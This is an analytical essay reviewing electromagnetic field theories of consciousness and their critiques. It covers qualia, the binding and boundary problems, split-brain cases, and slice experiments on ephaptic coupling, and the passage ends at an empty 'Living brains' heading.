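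In *Consciousness from neurons and waves*, John (2004) added a baseline called the "Ground State", in which the brain keeps its local field potentials near their most probable levels. He argued that departures from these levels carry the content of experience once reverberation has joined them together. On his account, a field is conscious only if it resonates across the brain and contains an improbable degree of order.

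McFadden notes that stable patterns in the EEG last about 80 milliseconds, which matches the window of 75 to 100 milliseconds within which people tend to experience events as simultaneous. John proposed that each pattern is one frame of perception, which would link a property of the field to a property of experience. But the timing presumably comes from the circuits that sustain the reverberation, so a theory about those circuits could explain it too.

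Lawrence Ward and Ramón Guevara place the conscious field in the thalamus. Jones and Hunt describe the reasons for this view in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*. Problems with the thalamus accompany several kinds of unconsciousness, including anaesthesia. The thalamus also controls much of the brain's synchrony. And people are aware only of the end results of sensory processing, which the cortex seems to send back to the thalamus. Ward and Guevara add that the field must be complex as well as strong, because an epileptic seizure produces strong, synchronous activity without consciousness.

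All of this evidence is about what the thalamus does, and it would support a theory about thalamic neurons at least as well as a field theory. But the cortex is better suited than the thalamus to building a strong field, because many thalamic cells have dendrites that spread in all directions, as stellate cells do.

Poom's hypothesis, published in November 2026, is that slow rhythms that keep large areas of the brain in step provide the experience of space, like a blank canvas, and that faster, more local rhythms provide the objects, colours and sounds within it. The slow rhythm is mainly alpha, at 8 to 12 cycles per second, and the fast one is gamma, above 30.

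Poom's evidence comes from known correlates. Alpha rhythms over the visual cortex increase when people close their eyes, and stronger alpha accompanies more vivid and stable mental images. The pattern of alpha across the scalp also follows where someone is directing attention, even when there is nothing to see. Gamma rhythms increase when people perceive objects or do demanding tasks. Poom recognizes that alpha is not enough for consciousness, since it persists under anaesthesia. He notes that alpha is less synchronized over long distances under anaesthesia, and takes this to mean that the canvas has to be coherent across the brain.

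The eyes-closed result is awkward for Poom, however. If alpha provides visual space, one might expect it to be strongest when people see a wide, detailed scene, but it weakens when they open their eyes. Poom could reply that coherence matters more than strength, but he would need to show that coherence varies with the experience of space. Gamma has a similar problem. Jones and Hunt note that some kinds of synchronous firing also occur under anaesthesia and in seizures.

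Poom links the spatial scale of experience to the wavelengths of brain rhythms, but physics gives slow rhythms no special connection with large spaces. An electromagnetic wave at 10 cycles per second would be far longer than the head. The wavelengths that fit inside a brain belong to waves of neural activity, which travel much more slowly than electromagnetic waves. How far the field reaches depends on how large an area is active in synchrony. Slow rhythms do tend to involve larger areas, but this is because of how neurons interact.

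### Barrett's complaint

Barrett (2014), in *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, complains that no earlier field theory had linked a physical property of the field to a property of experience. He calls what was missing "explanatory correlates", a term from Seth. Even if a neutral layer accompanied every experience, one could still ask what it had to do with seeing or smelling.

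The complaint is largely right about the rules for telling conscious fields from unconscious ones, but it is a little too sweeping. Köhler tried to match the shape of a current to the shape of a seen figure, and McFadden's main argument for his theory is that a field is unified in space, as experience is. Neither idea provides such a rule, though, since an unconscious field extends through space too.

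Barrett's alternative starts from integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is the information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. The theory bases this claim on experience, in which each conscious scene is a single whole and rules out a vast number of others. Existing measures of integrated information apply only to networks of separate units, and their results can depend on what the researcher counts as a unit.

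Barrett uses a photodiode, a light sensor that is either on or off, to show that the amount of information in a system depends on how it is described. Treated as a single unit with two states, the photodiode has one bit of information. But it also contains a wire full of electrons that constantly change state, and a description at that level would give a different number. Barrett argues that if consciousness is a basic property of matter, its amount cannot depend on an observer's choice of description. He therefore proposes measuring the information in a continuous field, which physics treats as fundamental.

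This reason for choosing fields comes from physics. Barrett also explains why the relevant field should be electromagnetic. The strong and weak nuclear forces barely reach beyond an atomic nucleus, and gravity only attracts, so it cannot build complex structures alone. Electromagnetism both attracts and repels, and it acts over large distances.

Barrett's rule is that the amount of consciousness in a patch of field equals the integrated information in it, but he has no formula for this quantity. He lists conditions that a formula must meet, such as giving the same result in any units or coordinates, and guesses that it might involve thermodynamic entropy. Without a formula, nobody can calculate whether the field of the cortex has more integrated information than that of the cerebellum. So Barrett cannot yet say which fields are conscious, although he has a feature of experience to explain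 and a reason to look for the explanation in fields.

### What would make one pattern red and another the smell of banana

Even a complete rule for identifying conscious fields would not settle what distinguishes one experience from another. Most field theorists answer that each quality has its own pattern, and the best-known evidence is Freeman's work on smell. Poom describes recordings from 60 electrodes over a rabbit's olfactory system. When the animal recognized a scent, all the electrodes picked up a wave of the same frequency, but its strength at each electrode varied with the scent. Freeman drew these differences as contour maps.

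Learning a new scent could alter the map for an old one. In Freeman's 1991 account of the work, a rabbit that had learned to recognize sawdust produced a consistent map for it, but that map changed after the rabbit learned to recognize banana.

If the smell of sawdust is identical to a field pattern, then either sawdust came to smell different to the rabbit or the identity concerns some feature that both maps share. The rabbit cannot report whether the smell changed, and no field theorist has identified such a shared feature. The change makes more sense if the maps reflect what the scent means to the animal, which was Freeman's interpretation.

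Pockett's theory faces a further difficulty. It relied on Freeman's maps from the start, but he recorded mainly from the olfactory bulb, the first brain area to process smell. The bulb is not six-layered cortex, so by her 2012 rule it cannot produce conscious fields. She could say that the bulb's patterns lead to conscious ones elsewhere, and she does note that other olfactory areas have six layers. But then Freeman's maps would not be examples of a field pattern being a smell.

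Jones and Hunt also question whether the pattern is spread across the whole area. Other studies found strong responses to an odour in isolated spots, and they think the strongest responses in Freeman's data were fairly isolated too. The weaker activity might come from cells that respond faintly to almost anything.

The evidence on colour comes closer to explaining structure. Jasper Hajonides and colleagues, whose work Poom cites, showed volunteers coloured stimuli and trained a statistical classifier on the pattern of voltages across the scalp. The classifier identified the colours better than chance, and similar colours produced similar patterns. The information came mainly from electrodes at the back of the head on the side opposite the stimulus, where visual signals arrive. This suggests that the classifier was picking up colour processing rather than the silent naming of colours.

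The last finding is the most interesting for field theories because people experience orange as closer to red than to blue, and a physical state with the same ordering would explain something about experience. However, the neurons that respond to orange also overlap more with those for red than with those for blue, so their currents would have the same ordering as the field. The stimuli also had this ordering.

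In monkeys, reddish hues produced unusually strong gamma rhythms in the primary visual cortex. But gamma strength also depends on a picture's size and contrast, so a strong gamma rhythm alone cannot be what makes an experience red.

Field theorists' proposals about qualia are mostly less specific than this evidence. Pockett suggests that the thickness and position of the layers distinguish one sense from another, while differences between neighbouring columns of cells distinguish experiences within a sense. The cortex is between 1 and 4.5 millimetres thick, but she does not say at what thickness a visual field would become an auditory one.

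Jones and Hunt raise another problem for Pockett. A person can see a red spot on the left or on the right. If the spatial form of the field determines the spot's color, they ask, what is left to determine its location? A field pattern has many properties and could encode both, but Pockett would have to say which properties encode color and which encode location.

Ward and Guevara argue that neurons are too alike to explain the difference between colour and sound. A spike in a visual nerve looks the same as a spike in an auditory one, so they attribute the difference to the structure of the thalamic field. But the field should be compared with the pattern of spikes across many neurons, not with a single spike. Which cells fire, and when, differs greatly between seeing and hearing, and these differences give the fields their different structures. Jones and Hunt conclude that the theory makes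 no precise, testable predictions about how different qualia arise.

At the other extreme, Hunt and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler propose in their own theory that some experience accompanies every electromagnetic field, and that shared resonance combines simple experiences into complex ones. The conscious part of the brain is then whatever is resonating together at the moment, and its slowest shared rhythm sets its limits. Their equation multiplies a system's capacity for consciousness by the frequency of that rhythm and by the time that passes. This gives a single number, so two experiences with the same capacity, rhythm and duration get the same result even if one is of red and the other of green. For specific qualia, Hunt proposes an atlas of resonance patterns, which nobody has yet filled in.

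Jones makes the most specific proposal. He matches proteins in nerve cells to qualities, pairing light-sensitive proteins in the eye with colours, certain ion channels with hot and cold, taste receptors with tastes, and the receptor for the hormone oxytocin with love. He predicts that researchers will eventually find a protein for every basic quality. His list is testable in a way that most field theories are not, but the sensory entries largely repeat what biologists already knew about which receptors detect which stimuli.

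Jones identifies the qualities with the proteins themselves, or with their fields, and uses the wider field along neural circuits mainly to unite those qualities in one mind. To explain why one protein might be red and another blue, he suggests the resonance of the protein's field, which nobody has measured, or the protein's mass. Mass would at least give each protein its own value, but it isn't a pattern in the electromagnetic field, and Jones does not explain why a slightly heavier protein should be blue.

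## Whether a field explains the unity of experience

Someone watching a yellow bus go by sees one object that is yellow, long and moving, and hears its engine as part of the same scene. The brain processes colour, shape, motion and sound in largely separate areas. The binding problem is the question of how these results combine into one experience. Field theorists think their theories have most to offer on this problem, because the brain's electromagnetic field already extends across those areas.

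Jones (2016), in *Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems*, divides the problem into how the brain unifies its processing and how unified processing produces a unified experience. The first part includes, for instance, how the brain registers that yellow belongs to a bus and not to the car behind it.

Theories about neurons have trouble explaining even the processing. One idea is that neurons representing the same object fire in synchrony, but if a display shows the same letter in several colours and places, synchrony can't link every colour and shape to its location at once. Another idea is that signals converge on a detector for the whole object, but then the brain would need detectors for countless objects that nobody has seen yet. Jones also quotes the neuroscientist Semir Zeki, who found no single area of cortex to which all the others send their output.

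### McFadden's argument

McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field*, gives the most developed argument that a field solves the problem:

1. Experience is unified. A person grasps a complex scene or idea as a whole.
2. Neurons combine information only over time, in a chain of steps.
3. A field combines information in space, at a single moment.
4. So the field is where experience is unified.

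He supports step 2 with the AND gate, a simple computer component with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output depends on both inputs but appears slightly later, when the inputs may already have changed. It also can't record what both inputs were, since three different pairs give 0.

McFadden thinks neurons have the same limits. Researchers have found cells that fire when a person sees the actress Jennifer Aniston, but such a cell encodes information only in its firing rate, which captures very little of what the person sees. By the time it fires, the cells that processed her eyes and hair may be processing another face.

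For step 3, he points out that gravity at any place on Earth combines the pull of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The electromagnetic field at a point likewise reflects all the charges around it. He compares the brain's field to a television broadcast that a thousand phones in different places can pick up.

In his 2002 paper, McFadden illustrates the problem with the impossible triangle, a drawing of three bars that join convincingly at each corner but could not form a solid object. He imagines replacing the neurons that process the drawing with people who signal to one another by shaking hands. The last person announces exactly what someone looking at the triangle would say. But each person knows only the handshakes they received, which might represent the thickness of one line or its angle, so nobody in the network sees the triangle or is puzzled by it.

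One could answer that the whole network sees it. McFadden calls this preposterous because he doesn't believe a network of neurons could be more aware than a network of people.

Poom instead imagines the neurons scattered throughout the Earth's volume, with about 10 cubic kilometres for each, and linked by optical fibres fast enough to keep signalling delays similar to those in a brain. If only the connections matter, this network should have a unified experience, which Poom finds hard to accept. Many people will agree with him, but the argument depends on whether a field explains unity any better than the scattered neurons do.

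### What neurons hold at one moment

Some philosophers and psychologists, including Daniel Dennett and Susan Blackmore, question step 1, arguing that the rich, unified scene is partly an illusion. McFadden accepts that people take in far less than they suppose, perhaps five or six objects at a time, but replies that each object still has several features that belong together. This seems right, and it is enough for his argument.

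Step 2 is more doubtful. A logic gate can drop its inputs as soon as it has produced an output, but neurons in different areas often stay active together for much longer than a signal takes to pass between them. When someone watches the bus, some neurons respond to its colour while others respond to its motion.

The brain's slow electromagnetic field follows neural currents almost without delay, so it reflects colour and motion together only when the currents do. Otherwise, the field has nothing to combine. The field therefore has no advantage over neurons in timing, and any advantage must come from how it connects things in space.

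McFadden anticipates part of this. He allows that many neurons might represent different aspects of a face at once, but says they are no more physically connected to one another than to the rest of the body. His argument then depends on whether the field connects them any better.

### Where the combining happens

Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields, are local. The field has a strength and direction at each point, and how it changes at a point depends only on conditions at and immediately around that point. Physicists speak of "the" electromagnetic field because the same equations apply everywhere. The ocean's temperature is a single field in much the same sense, but that is no reason to think the ocean is a single subject of experience.

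McFadden's question about the people therefore applies to the field too, since we can ask which point sees the triangle. The value at a point is only the total of the contributions from many sources. Contributions of 2 and 3 units in the same direction produce a field of 5 units, as do contributions of 1 and 4. McFadden objects to the AND gate because it loses information in the same way. A phone can recover one programme from many overlapping broadcasts, but only with a tuner and by sampling the signal over time. McFadden could say that the whole field sees the triangle, but he rejected the corresponding answer for the whole network.

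Fields from different sources also add without affecting one another. If the neurons processing colour produce a field **E**₁ and those processing shape produce **E**₂, the field at any position **r** is

$$\mathbf{E}(\mathbf{r}) = \mathbf{E}_1(\mathbf{r}) + \mathbf{E}_2(\mathbf{r})$$

Here **E**₁ is the same field those currents would have produced without **E**₂. This property, called superposition, holds in any linear medium, where doubling the currents doubles the field. The fluid between neurons is close to linear.

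Hunt (2026), in *The goo that binds us*, argues that superposition itself binds features, because overlapping fields strengthen each other where features are consistent and cancel where they conflict. But whether two fields strengthen each other depends on their directions and timing, not on whether the features belong to the same object. Suppose a yellow bus passes a blue car, and separate groups of neurons respond to yellow, blue, bus and car. Their four fields add up to the same total whichever vehicle is yellow, unless the neurons have already matched the colours to the vehicles.

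McFadden's own design for an AND gate that works through a field has the same limitation. It has two transmitters, each either oscillating or silent, and a receiver that should respond only if both are oscillating. If each active transmitter contributes one unit, the field at the receiver is 0, 1 or 2. The receiver distinguishes 2 from 1 by responding only above a threshold, which addition alone can't do. So only the addition is spread through the space of the field, although McFadden says the entire computation is.

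In the brain, the receivers are neurons, whose ion channels have a strongly nonlinear response to voltage. Noticing what is wrong with the impossible triangle requires something similar, because adding three field patterns together does not compare them. A system has to compare the corners to find that each bar seems to lie in front of the next, all the way round.

McFadden also uses the field's unity to explain why people struggle to read and hold a conversation at the same time. He says two thoughts in one field interfere like waves from two stones thrown into a pond. But small ripples pass through each other and carry on unchanged. One thought can disrupt another only if neurons respond to the combined field or both tasks need the same neurons.

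A field theorist can accept all this and say that the field and the neurons form a loop, in which the field adds up activity from many cells and the cells respond to the total. McFadden's theory includes such a loop, which could be a real form of integration if the field affects neurons strongly enough. But the loop works over time, as a chain of neurons does, so the contrast between steps 2 and 3 disappears.

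### Unity across the whole brain

McFadden estimates that one neuron's field reaches only about 0.08 millimetres and includes at most 200 other neurons. Pockett expects the field patterns that distinguish one experience from another to fade within a few millimetres. But the brain areas most involved in processing colour and motion are centimetres apart, and those for hearing are elsewhere. When neurons across a large area fire in synchrony, their combined field reaches further but has little fine detail.

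Jones suggests that fields bind colour and shape in brain maps where the neurons for each point in an image are close together. This might explain how the yellow of a bus is united with its shape, but it hardly explains how they are united with the sound of its engine.

For longer distances, McFadden relies on groups of synchronized neurons that strengthen the field and pass its information on. Pockett had objected that field patterns smear as they spread. McFadden replied that the distortion does not matter if the same firing always has the same effect on the receiving neurons. This is a good answer about communication, but relays pass information from place to place over time, and in his account they run through networks of nerve fibres. His account of unity across the brain therefore depends on the kind of process that, according to step 2, cannot produce it.

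Hunt emphasizes the speed of field effects, citing work that suggests they cross brain tissue at about 50 kilometres a second, far faster than nerve signals. At that speed, they would cross a 15-centimetre brain in 3 microseconds, although Hunt's paper mostly gives the figure in milliseconds by mistake. Speed might help the brain coordinate its activity, but exchanging messages quickly doesn't turn two people into one person, so speed alone doesn't explain why experience is unified.

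### Does a unified experience need a unified carrier?

McFadden's argument also needs the assumption, missing from the four steps, that whatever carries a unified experience must itself be physically unified. He starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's remark that "information is physical" and concludes that integrated information needs a physically integrated carrier.

This doesn't follow. A representation's own properties can differ from those it represents things as having. The word "yellow" can be printed in black. A photograph of a bus may be stored in fragments across a computer's disk, but it is still a photograph of one bus.

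In 1956, the philosopher U. T. Place described a related mistake, which he called the phenomenological fallacy. Closer To Truth's *Place’s Empirical Identity and the Phenomenological Fallacy* explains it as the assumption that people who describe how things look are describing objects on a kind of screen inside the head. Someone who has a green after-image is having the kind of experience that a green surface would normally give her, but nothing in her brain is green. Place was defending the idea that consciousness is a brain process, but his point also applies to unity. Someone who says a scene looks unified may be describing how it appears, which doesn't show that anything in her brain has the same unity.

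Field theorists come close to this mistake when they argue from smoothness. Jones says that neurons are too grainy to account for smooth areas of colour in an image, whereas strong fields are continuous. Poom says that the field's continuity matches the seamlessness of perceived space. But a digital photograph of a clear sky is made of separate pixels, and the sky looks smooth if the viewer can't detect the gaps. An experience could be smooth in the same way, because the brain does not represent any gaps.

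A better reply, from Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, is that even an illusion of unity is an experience, and that several pieces of information must be present together in it. Another is Poom's argument that computations and symbols have meaning only for an outside observer. A stored photograph shows one bus because somebody can open the file, but the brain has no outside observer to read it.

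These replies are partly convincing because "unity" has two meanings here. A bus can appear to be one object, and seeing the bus and hearing its engine can be parts of one person's experience. The distinction between a representation and what it represents accounts well for the apparent unity of the bus, but it doesn't explain why one person has both experiences together.

But the field's continuity doesn't explain this either. If two people stand with their heads touching, one watching the bus and the other listening to it with closed eyes, a single continuous field runs through both brains, yet neither person has both experiences.

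### Where one subject ends

McFadden says there is "only ever one EM field in the brain", but he also says the universe has a single electromagnetic field. If belonging to one field were enough to unite experiences, everyone would share a mind. Any theory that explains how experiences combine must also explain where the combining stops, which is the boundary problem.

The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg set the problem out in detail in 1998. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had already asked in 1951 why a unified consciousness exists at the level of his body rather than that of a cell or a state. The question has received little attention since. When Gómez-Emilsson and Percy searched a research database in 2023, they found 92 papers on the binding problem and consciousness but only five on the boundary problem. They divide it into five questions:

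- Why is there a sharp edge between what a person experiences and everything else?
- Why don't people experience the world at the level of smaller systems inside the brain?
- Why don't they experience it at the level of larger systems, such as a choir or a city?
- Why can't one person share another's experiences?
- Why does a subject seem to last from one moment to the next?

Many field theorists point out that the brain's field weakens rapidly with distance. This could explain why people near each other don't share experiences, but a gradual decline doesn't determine where one mind ends, and any minimum strength chosen as the boundary would be arbitrary. Nor does it explain why the many strong fields inside one brain don't each have a separate mind. Hunt proposes that a mind extends as far as its slowest shared rhythm, but the members of a choir might share an even slower rhythm, which would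 imply that they form a single mind.

### The topology proposal

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for sharp boundaries in the field's topology, the features of its shape that survive stretching and bending. A field line, which follows the field's direction from point to point, either closes on itself or doesn't, so a boundary made of closed lines would not depend on a chosen field strength. They propose that closed structures could briefly stop a pocket of the field from exchanging energy with its surroundings at the same wavelengths, and that each such pocket would be a separate subject of experience.

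They imagine that a human-scale pocket is several centimetres across and lasts perhaps a few milliseconds. Other pockets, larger or smaller, would have their own experiences, most of them very simple and brief. To explain why a person's experience seems continuous, they suggest that only one pocket at a time encloses the activity of the brain's immediate memory, so each new pocket contains traces of the last.

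They also want a boundary that every observer can agree on. Exact synchrony cannot provide one because, according to relativity, people moving relative to one another can disagree about which events happen at the same time. For two people passing at walking pace, the disagreement across a brain 15 centimetres long is only about two billionths of a billionth of a second, which a theory that allows approximate synchrony can ignore.

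The more serious difficulty is whether the brain's field can form sealed pockets at all. The potential always falls along a line of the brain's slow electric field, so the line can never return to its starting point. Magnetic field lines normally close, but many pass out through the skull, which is why magnetoencephalography can detect the brain's magnetic field from outside. A closed line also doesn't seal off a region. Even if closed lines completely surrounded a region, other fields would pass through them in a linear medium.

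Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite knotted beams of light and eruptions on the Sun as evidence that field topology has real effects. The original solutions for knotted light describe waves in empty space. In the Sun, moving, electrically charged gas drags the magnetic field along, so twisted structures can last and store energy. Brain tissue conducts poorly and hardly moves, and its field simply follows the currents flowing at that moment.

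The explanation of continuity also has a gap. It assumes that each piece of activity belongs to only one pocket at a time. But the theory also allows pockets inside larger pockets, and activity in an inner pocket would then belong to both. The theory would still need to explain why a person's experience belongs to one rather than the other.

In *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, Gómez-Emilsson later lists what would make the proposal more than suggestive, and says that none of it has been achieved yet. Researchers would need to identify the relevant features of the field, find them at the right scale in brains, and show that they change when the unity of experience changes. Disturbing those features would also have to alter experience in ways that synchrony or the flow of information doesn't predict.

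He also concedes that a boundary would not unite what is inside it, since the field within a pocket still consists of points that respond only to their neighbours. He tentatively suggests treating the pocket as a single object extended in time, lasting perhaps tens of milliseconds, so that signals can cross it while it exists. But nerve signals can also cross much of the brain in that time, so if unity can build up over tens of milliseconds, a field explains it no better than nerve signals do.

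### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Whatever a patient sees on her left goes to the right hemisphere, while the left hemisphere usually controls speech. In classic tests, a patient might say she had seen nothing on the left while her left hand picked out the matching object. Many researchers concluded that such patients have two separate consciousnesses.

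Split-brain results look awkward for a theory that bases unity on the field, because the operation cuts nerve fibres but leaves the field continuous. McFadden replies that a field's effects are too local to unite the hemispheres without relays of synchronized neurons, which the surgery cuts. His answer fits the classic tests, but it implies that whether there is one consciousness or two depends on nerve fibres, and a theory about neurons implies the same without needing a field.

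Poom thinks the patients may have only one consciousness, and that field theory can explain why. He cites research in which they behaved as a single agent but could not combine information from the two sides of their vision. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could indicate whether and where something had appeared on either side. The patients could do this in speech or with either hand, but they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right.

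Poom suggests that slow rhythms in the field cross the gap between the hemispheres and preserve a unified sense of space, while fast gamma rhythms, which he associates with the details of objects, cannot cross it. This matches what the patients can and can't do, but slowness alone doesn't make a field reach further.

The operation also leaves other connections between the hemispheres, including pathways through the brainstem. These might keep slow rhythms coordinated and let each side influence the patient's answers. To support the field explanation, researchers would have to show that the field, rather than these connections, keeps the hemispheres coordinated.

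## Whether the field changes what neurons do

When someone sees a yellow bus and says so, neurons drive the muscles of her mouth. If the conscious field has no effect on neurons, her experience of the bus plays no part in what she says about it, or in anything else she does. McFadden's account of unity also requires neurons to respond to the field they produce.

In ephaptic coupling, one neuron affects another through the electric field between them, without a synapse. Experiments on slices of brain tissue show that weak fields change the timing of neurons' firing. It is less clear how much this matters in a living brain, or what it implies about experience.

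### Gold, wire and mica in the visual cortex

Köhler proposed that currents spread sideways through the visual cortex in the shape of whatever an animal is looking at. Metal conducts much better than brain tissue, so metal in the cortex should divert the currents and distort what the animal sees. In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tested this by placing gold pins and strips of gold foil in the visual cortex of monkeys. According to Hunt and MacIver's *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026), the monkeys' vision was not disrupted. Lashley's team concluded that Köhler's currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration".

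Roger Sperry and his colleagues followed in 1955 with an experiment on cats that had learned to tell similar shapes apart. They made cuts throughout the visual cortex, and in some cats they also left pieces of tantalum wire there. In a companion experiment, Sperry inserted insulating plates of mica. The cats could still tell the shapes apart almost as well as before.

MacIver replies that shields on the brain's surface would hardly affect inward currents, which he believes are stronger. But Lashley's pins and Sperry's wires went into the cortex, and there is only weak evidence that the field is strongest near the middle of the brain. Hunt and MacIver add that the field pervades the whole brain, so a disturbance at the surface cannot remove it. That is true, but Köhler's theory was about the visual cortex, which is where Lashley and Sperry put the metal.

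Field theorists have a better reply, based on the physics of the materials. Metal in a salty fluid conducts weak, slowly changing currents poorly, because charge collects on its surface and opposes them. Köhler proposed nearly steady currents, so the gold may have diverted much less of them than Lashley expected. Mica blocks currents no matter how fast they change, but upright plates in the cortex block only sideways currents. Pyramidal cells drive current mostly up and down, parallel to the plates, and this current produces most of the field in modern theories.

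The mica results are good evidence against Köhler's theory and weaker evidence against his successors' theories. The experiments are still a problem for a theory in which the fine shape of the field determines what an animal sees, because the cuts, wires and plates should all have changed that shape to some degree.

### How a field shifts a neuron's voltage

The voltage across a neuron's membrane is the potential inside the cell minus the potential outside. Suppose a field makes the fluid at the top of a pyramidal cell 1 millivolt more positive than the fluid at the bottom. The inside of the cell conducts well and the membrane largely separates it from the fluid, so its potential settles near the fluid's average potential along the cell. The membrane voltage therefore falls by about half a millivolt at the top and rises by about the same amount at the bottom, which brings the bottom slightly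 closer to firing.

If the potential of the fluid rose equally all around the cell, the inside would rise with it and the membrane voltage would stay the same. The effect therefore depends on how much the potential differs from one end of the cell to the other. Long cells that lie along the field respond more than compact ones. For a straight, unbranched dendrite in a uniform field, the shift at each end is

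$$\Delta V = E\lambda \tanh\left(\frac{L}{2\lambda}\right)$$

Here Δ*V* is the size of the shift in millivolts, *E* is the field strength along the dendrite in millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm), and *L* is the dendrite's length in millimetres. The length constant λ is the distance over which a steady voltage inside a long dendrite fades to about 37 per cent of its starting value. The function tanh is close to the value in the brackets when that value is small, and levels off at 1 when it is large. If *L* and λ are both 1 millimetre, a field of 1 mV/mm shifts each end by 0.46 millivolts.

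A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by 10 millivolts or more before it fires, so a shift of half a millivolt can't make it fire. But the shift can change the timing of a neuron that is already about to fire. If synaptic input takes 100 milliseconds to raise the voltage by the last 10 millivolts, the voltage climbs by a tenth of a millivolt each millisecond, so an extra half a millivolt brings the spike forward by 5 milliseconds.

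### Weak fields in slices of cortex

Most of the evidence comes from slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish. Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick used slices of ferret visual cortex, which produce a slow rhythm like that of deep sleep. They reported in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity* (2010) that weak fields strengthened and synchronized this rhythm. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* gives the threshold they found as 0.5 volts per metre (0.5 mV/mm).

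Their experiment also came closer to natural conditions than earlier ones. *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* explains that previous work had mostly applied artificial waveforms to the hippocampus. Fröhlich and McCormick also played back fields recorded in living animals, and these clearly strengthened the rhythm. In another test, electronics monitored the slice's activity and adjusted the applied field in response, in real time. This also changed the rhythm, as expected if neurons respond to the field they generate.

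In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues measured the effect on single cells. They used slices of cortex from young rats and blocked the synapses with drugs so that neurons could not respond to signals from their neighbours. One fine electrode produced an oscillating field near the cell, and others recorded the potentials inside and just outside it. A field of about 3 mV/mm changed the membrane voltage by about 0.15 mV. That is less than the formula gives for a 1-millimetre dendrite, partly because the field from a small electrode fades quickly along the cell.

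The researchers then injected a steady current into each cell to make it fire a few times a second. Adding the field didn't change the number of spikes but changed their timing. They scored the timing from 0, where spikes are spread evenly across the field's cycle, to 1, where they all fall at the same point in it. With the field oscillating once a second, the score was 0.046 at a field strength of 0.74 mV/mm and 0.145 at 5.86 mV/mm.

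These numbers are small. If firing rises and falls smoothly over the cycle, a score of 0.046 means that a spike is about 9 per cent more likely than average at the best moment and 9 per cent less likely at the worst. At the strongest field, the figure is 29 per cent. But a cortical neuron can receive signals from thousands of others, and a slight bias that they all share is easier to detect than the same bias in just one. When the team recorded from four neighbouring neurons together, a field strong enough to bias the timing of one tended to make all four fire closer to the same phase.

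Anastassiou was also the senior researcher on a larger study, *Cell class-specific electric field entrainment of neural activity* (Lee, Kozalakis and colleagues, 2023). It tested pyramidal cells and two types of inhibitory cell from mice, and a few human pyramidal cells from tissue removed during surgery. Fields changed the membrane voltage by similar amounts in all three types of mouse cell and at every frequency up to 100 cycles per second, but their effect on spikes depended on the cell type. Mouse pyramidal cells, which fired about eight times a second, followed fields at both 8 and 140 cycles per second. One inhibitory type, which fired about 130 times a second, mainly followed the highest-frequency field.

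The 2011 team found the strongest effects at slow frequencies. At 30 cycles per second, the field had to reach 5.58 mV/mm to have a clear effect. Lee and colleagues found that pyramidal cells also followed very fast fields, and they suggest that the age of the animals may explain the difference. Their main comparisons used the strongest stimulation, which produced about 23 mV/mm next to the cell body, far more than most natural rhythms produce. However, they reported similar timing effects at their weakest setting, and again the firing rate did not change at any strength.

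### Where the figure of 0.74 comes from

Hunt writes that fields entrain neurons "at thresholds as low as 0.74 mV/mm", citing the 2024 journal version of the study by Lee and colleagues. The weakest field in the preprint of that study was about 1 to 2 mV/mm. The 0.74 figure matches the weakest field in the 2011 experiment on rats.

The lowest of the four field strengths that the researchers tried averaged 0.74 mV/mm across cells, with a standard deviation of 0.53 mV/mm. It had an effect when the field oscillated once a second. A weaker field might also have worked at that frequency, so 0.74 mV/mm was not a threshold. At 30 cycles per second, that strength was far too weak to have a clear effect.

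Other experiments have found effects below 0.74 mV/mm. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* cites one in which brief pulses of 0.298 mV/mm altered the firing of groups of neurons in the rat hippocampus. Hunt's general point that neurons can respond to fields as weak as the brain's own therefore still holds despite the correction. But there is no single threshold, because the weakest field that affects neurons depends on the cell, the frequency and how many neurons respond together.

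### Fields that the tissue produces itself

Experiments with applied fields show what neurons can respond to. It is harder to show that neurons respond to each other's fields, because neurons close enough to share a field are usually also connected by synapses. One solution is to cut the tissue to sever those connections.

*Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* describes experiments on neighbouring pieces of cortex with no synapses between them. Slow oscillations in one piece altered the rhythm of the other, but only if their layers lined up. This fits the physics of dipoles, because the field of an active piece reverses direction between its layers and the region beyond them, and so acts on the wrong part of a misaligned neighbour.

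The best-known example comes from the hippocampus. In *Fields or firings?*, Hunt and Jones consider the work of Dominique Durand's team at Case Western Reserve University the strongest evidence for ephaptic coupling. In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang, Durand and colleagues studied slow waves, occurring less than once a second, in slices of mouse hippocampus. When they cut a slice completely in two, the waves still crossed the cut. Hunt and MacIver report that waves crossed gaps of up to 400 micrometres, which no synapse could span.

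A later experiment on hippocampal slices used a laser to start weaker oscillations that did not make the cells fire. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* reports that these also crossed a complete cut, at every frequency tested from 5 to 50 cycles per second. They travelled at 0.10 to 0.13 metres per second in six slices. A wave at this speed covers 0.4 millimetres in about 4 milliseconds, while a chemical spreading through fluid would need around 40 seconds, so a field can explain the crossing but the spread of chemicals can't.

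If the field passes a wave from cell to cell at 0.1 metres per second, the wave would take a second and a half to cross a 15-centimetre brain. This is a problem for Hunt's argument that fields let the brain integrate information almost instantly. The field itself spreads through tissue very fast, but it is strong enough to affect only nearby cells, and those cells must respond before the wave can go further. By Hunt's own figures, nerve fibres carry signals at 10 to 100 metres per second, which is at least 100 times faster than the wave.

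The hippocampus is also well suited to ephaptic coupling, because its pyramidal cells are densely packed and point the same way. A wave that crosses a cut there shows that neurons can pass activity on through a field, but not that they do so elsewhere in the brain, or how much the field adds where synapses are intact.

### Living brains

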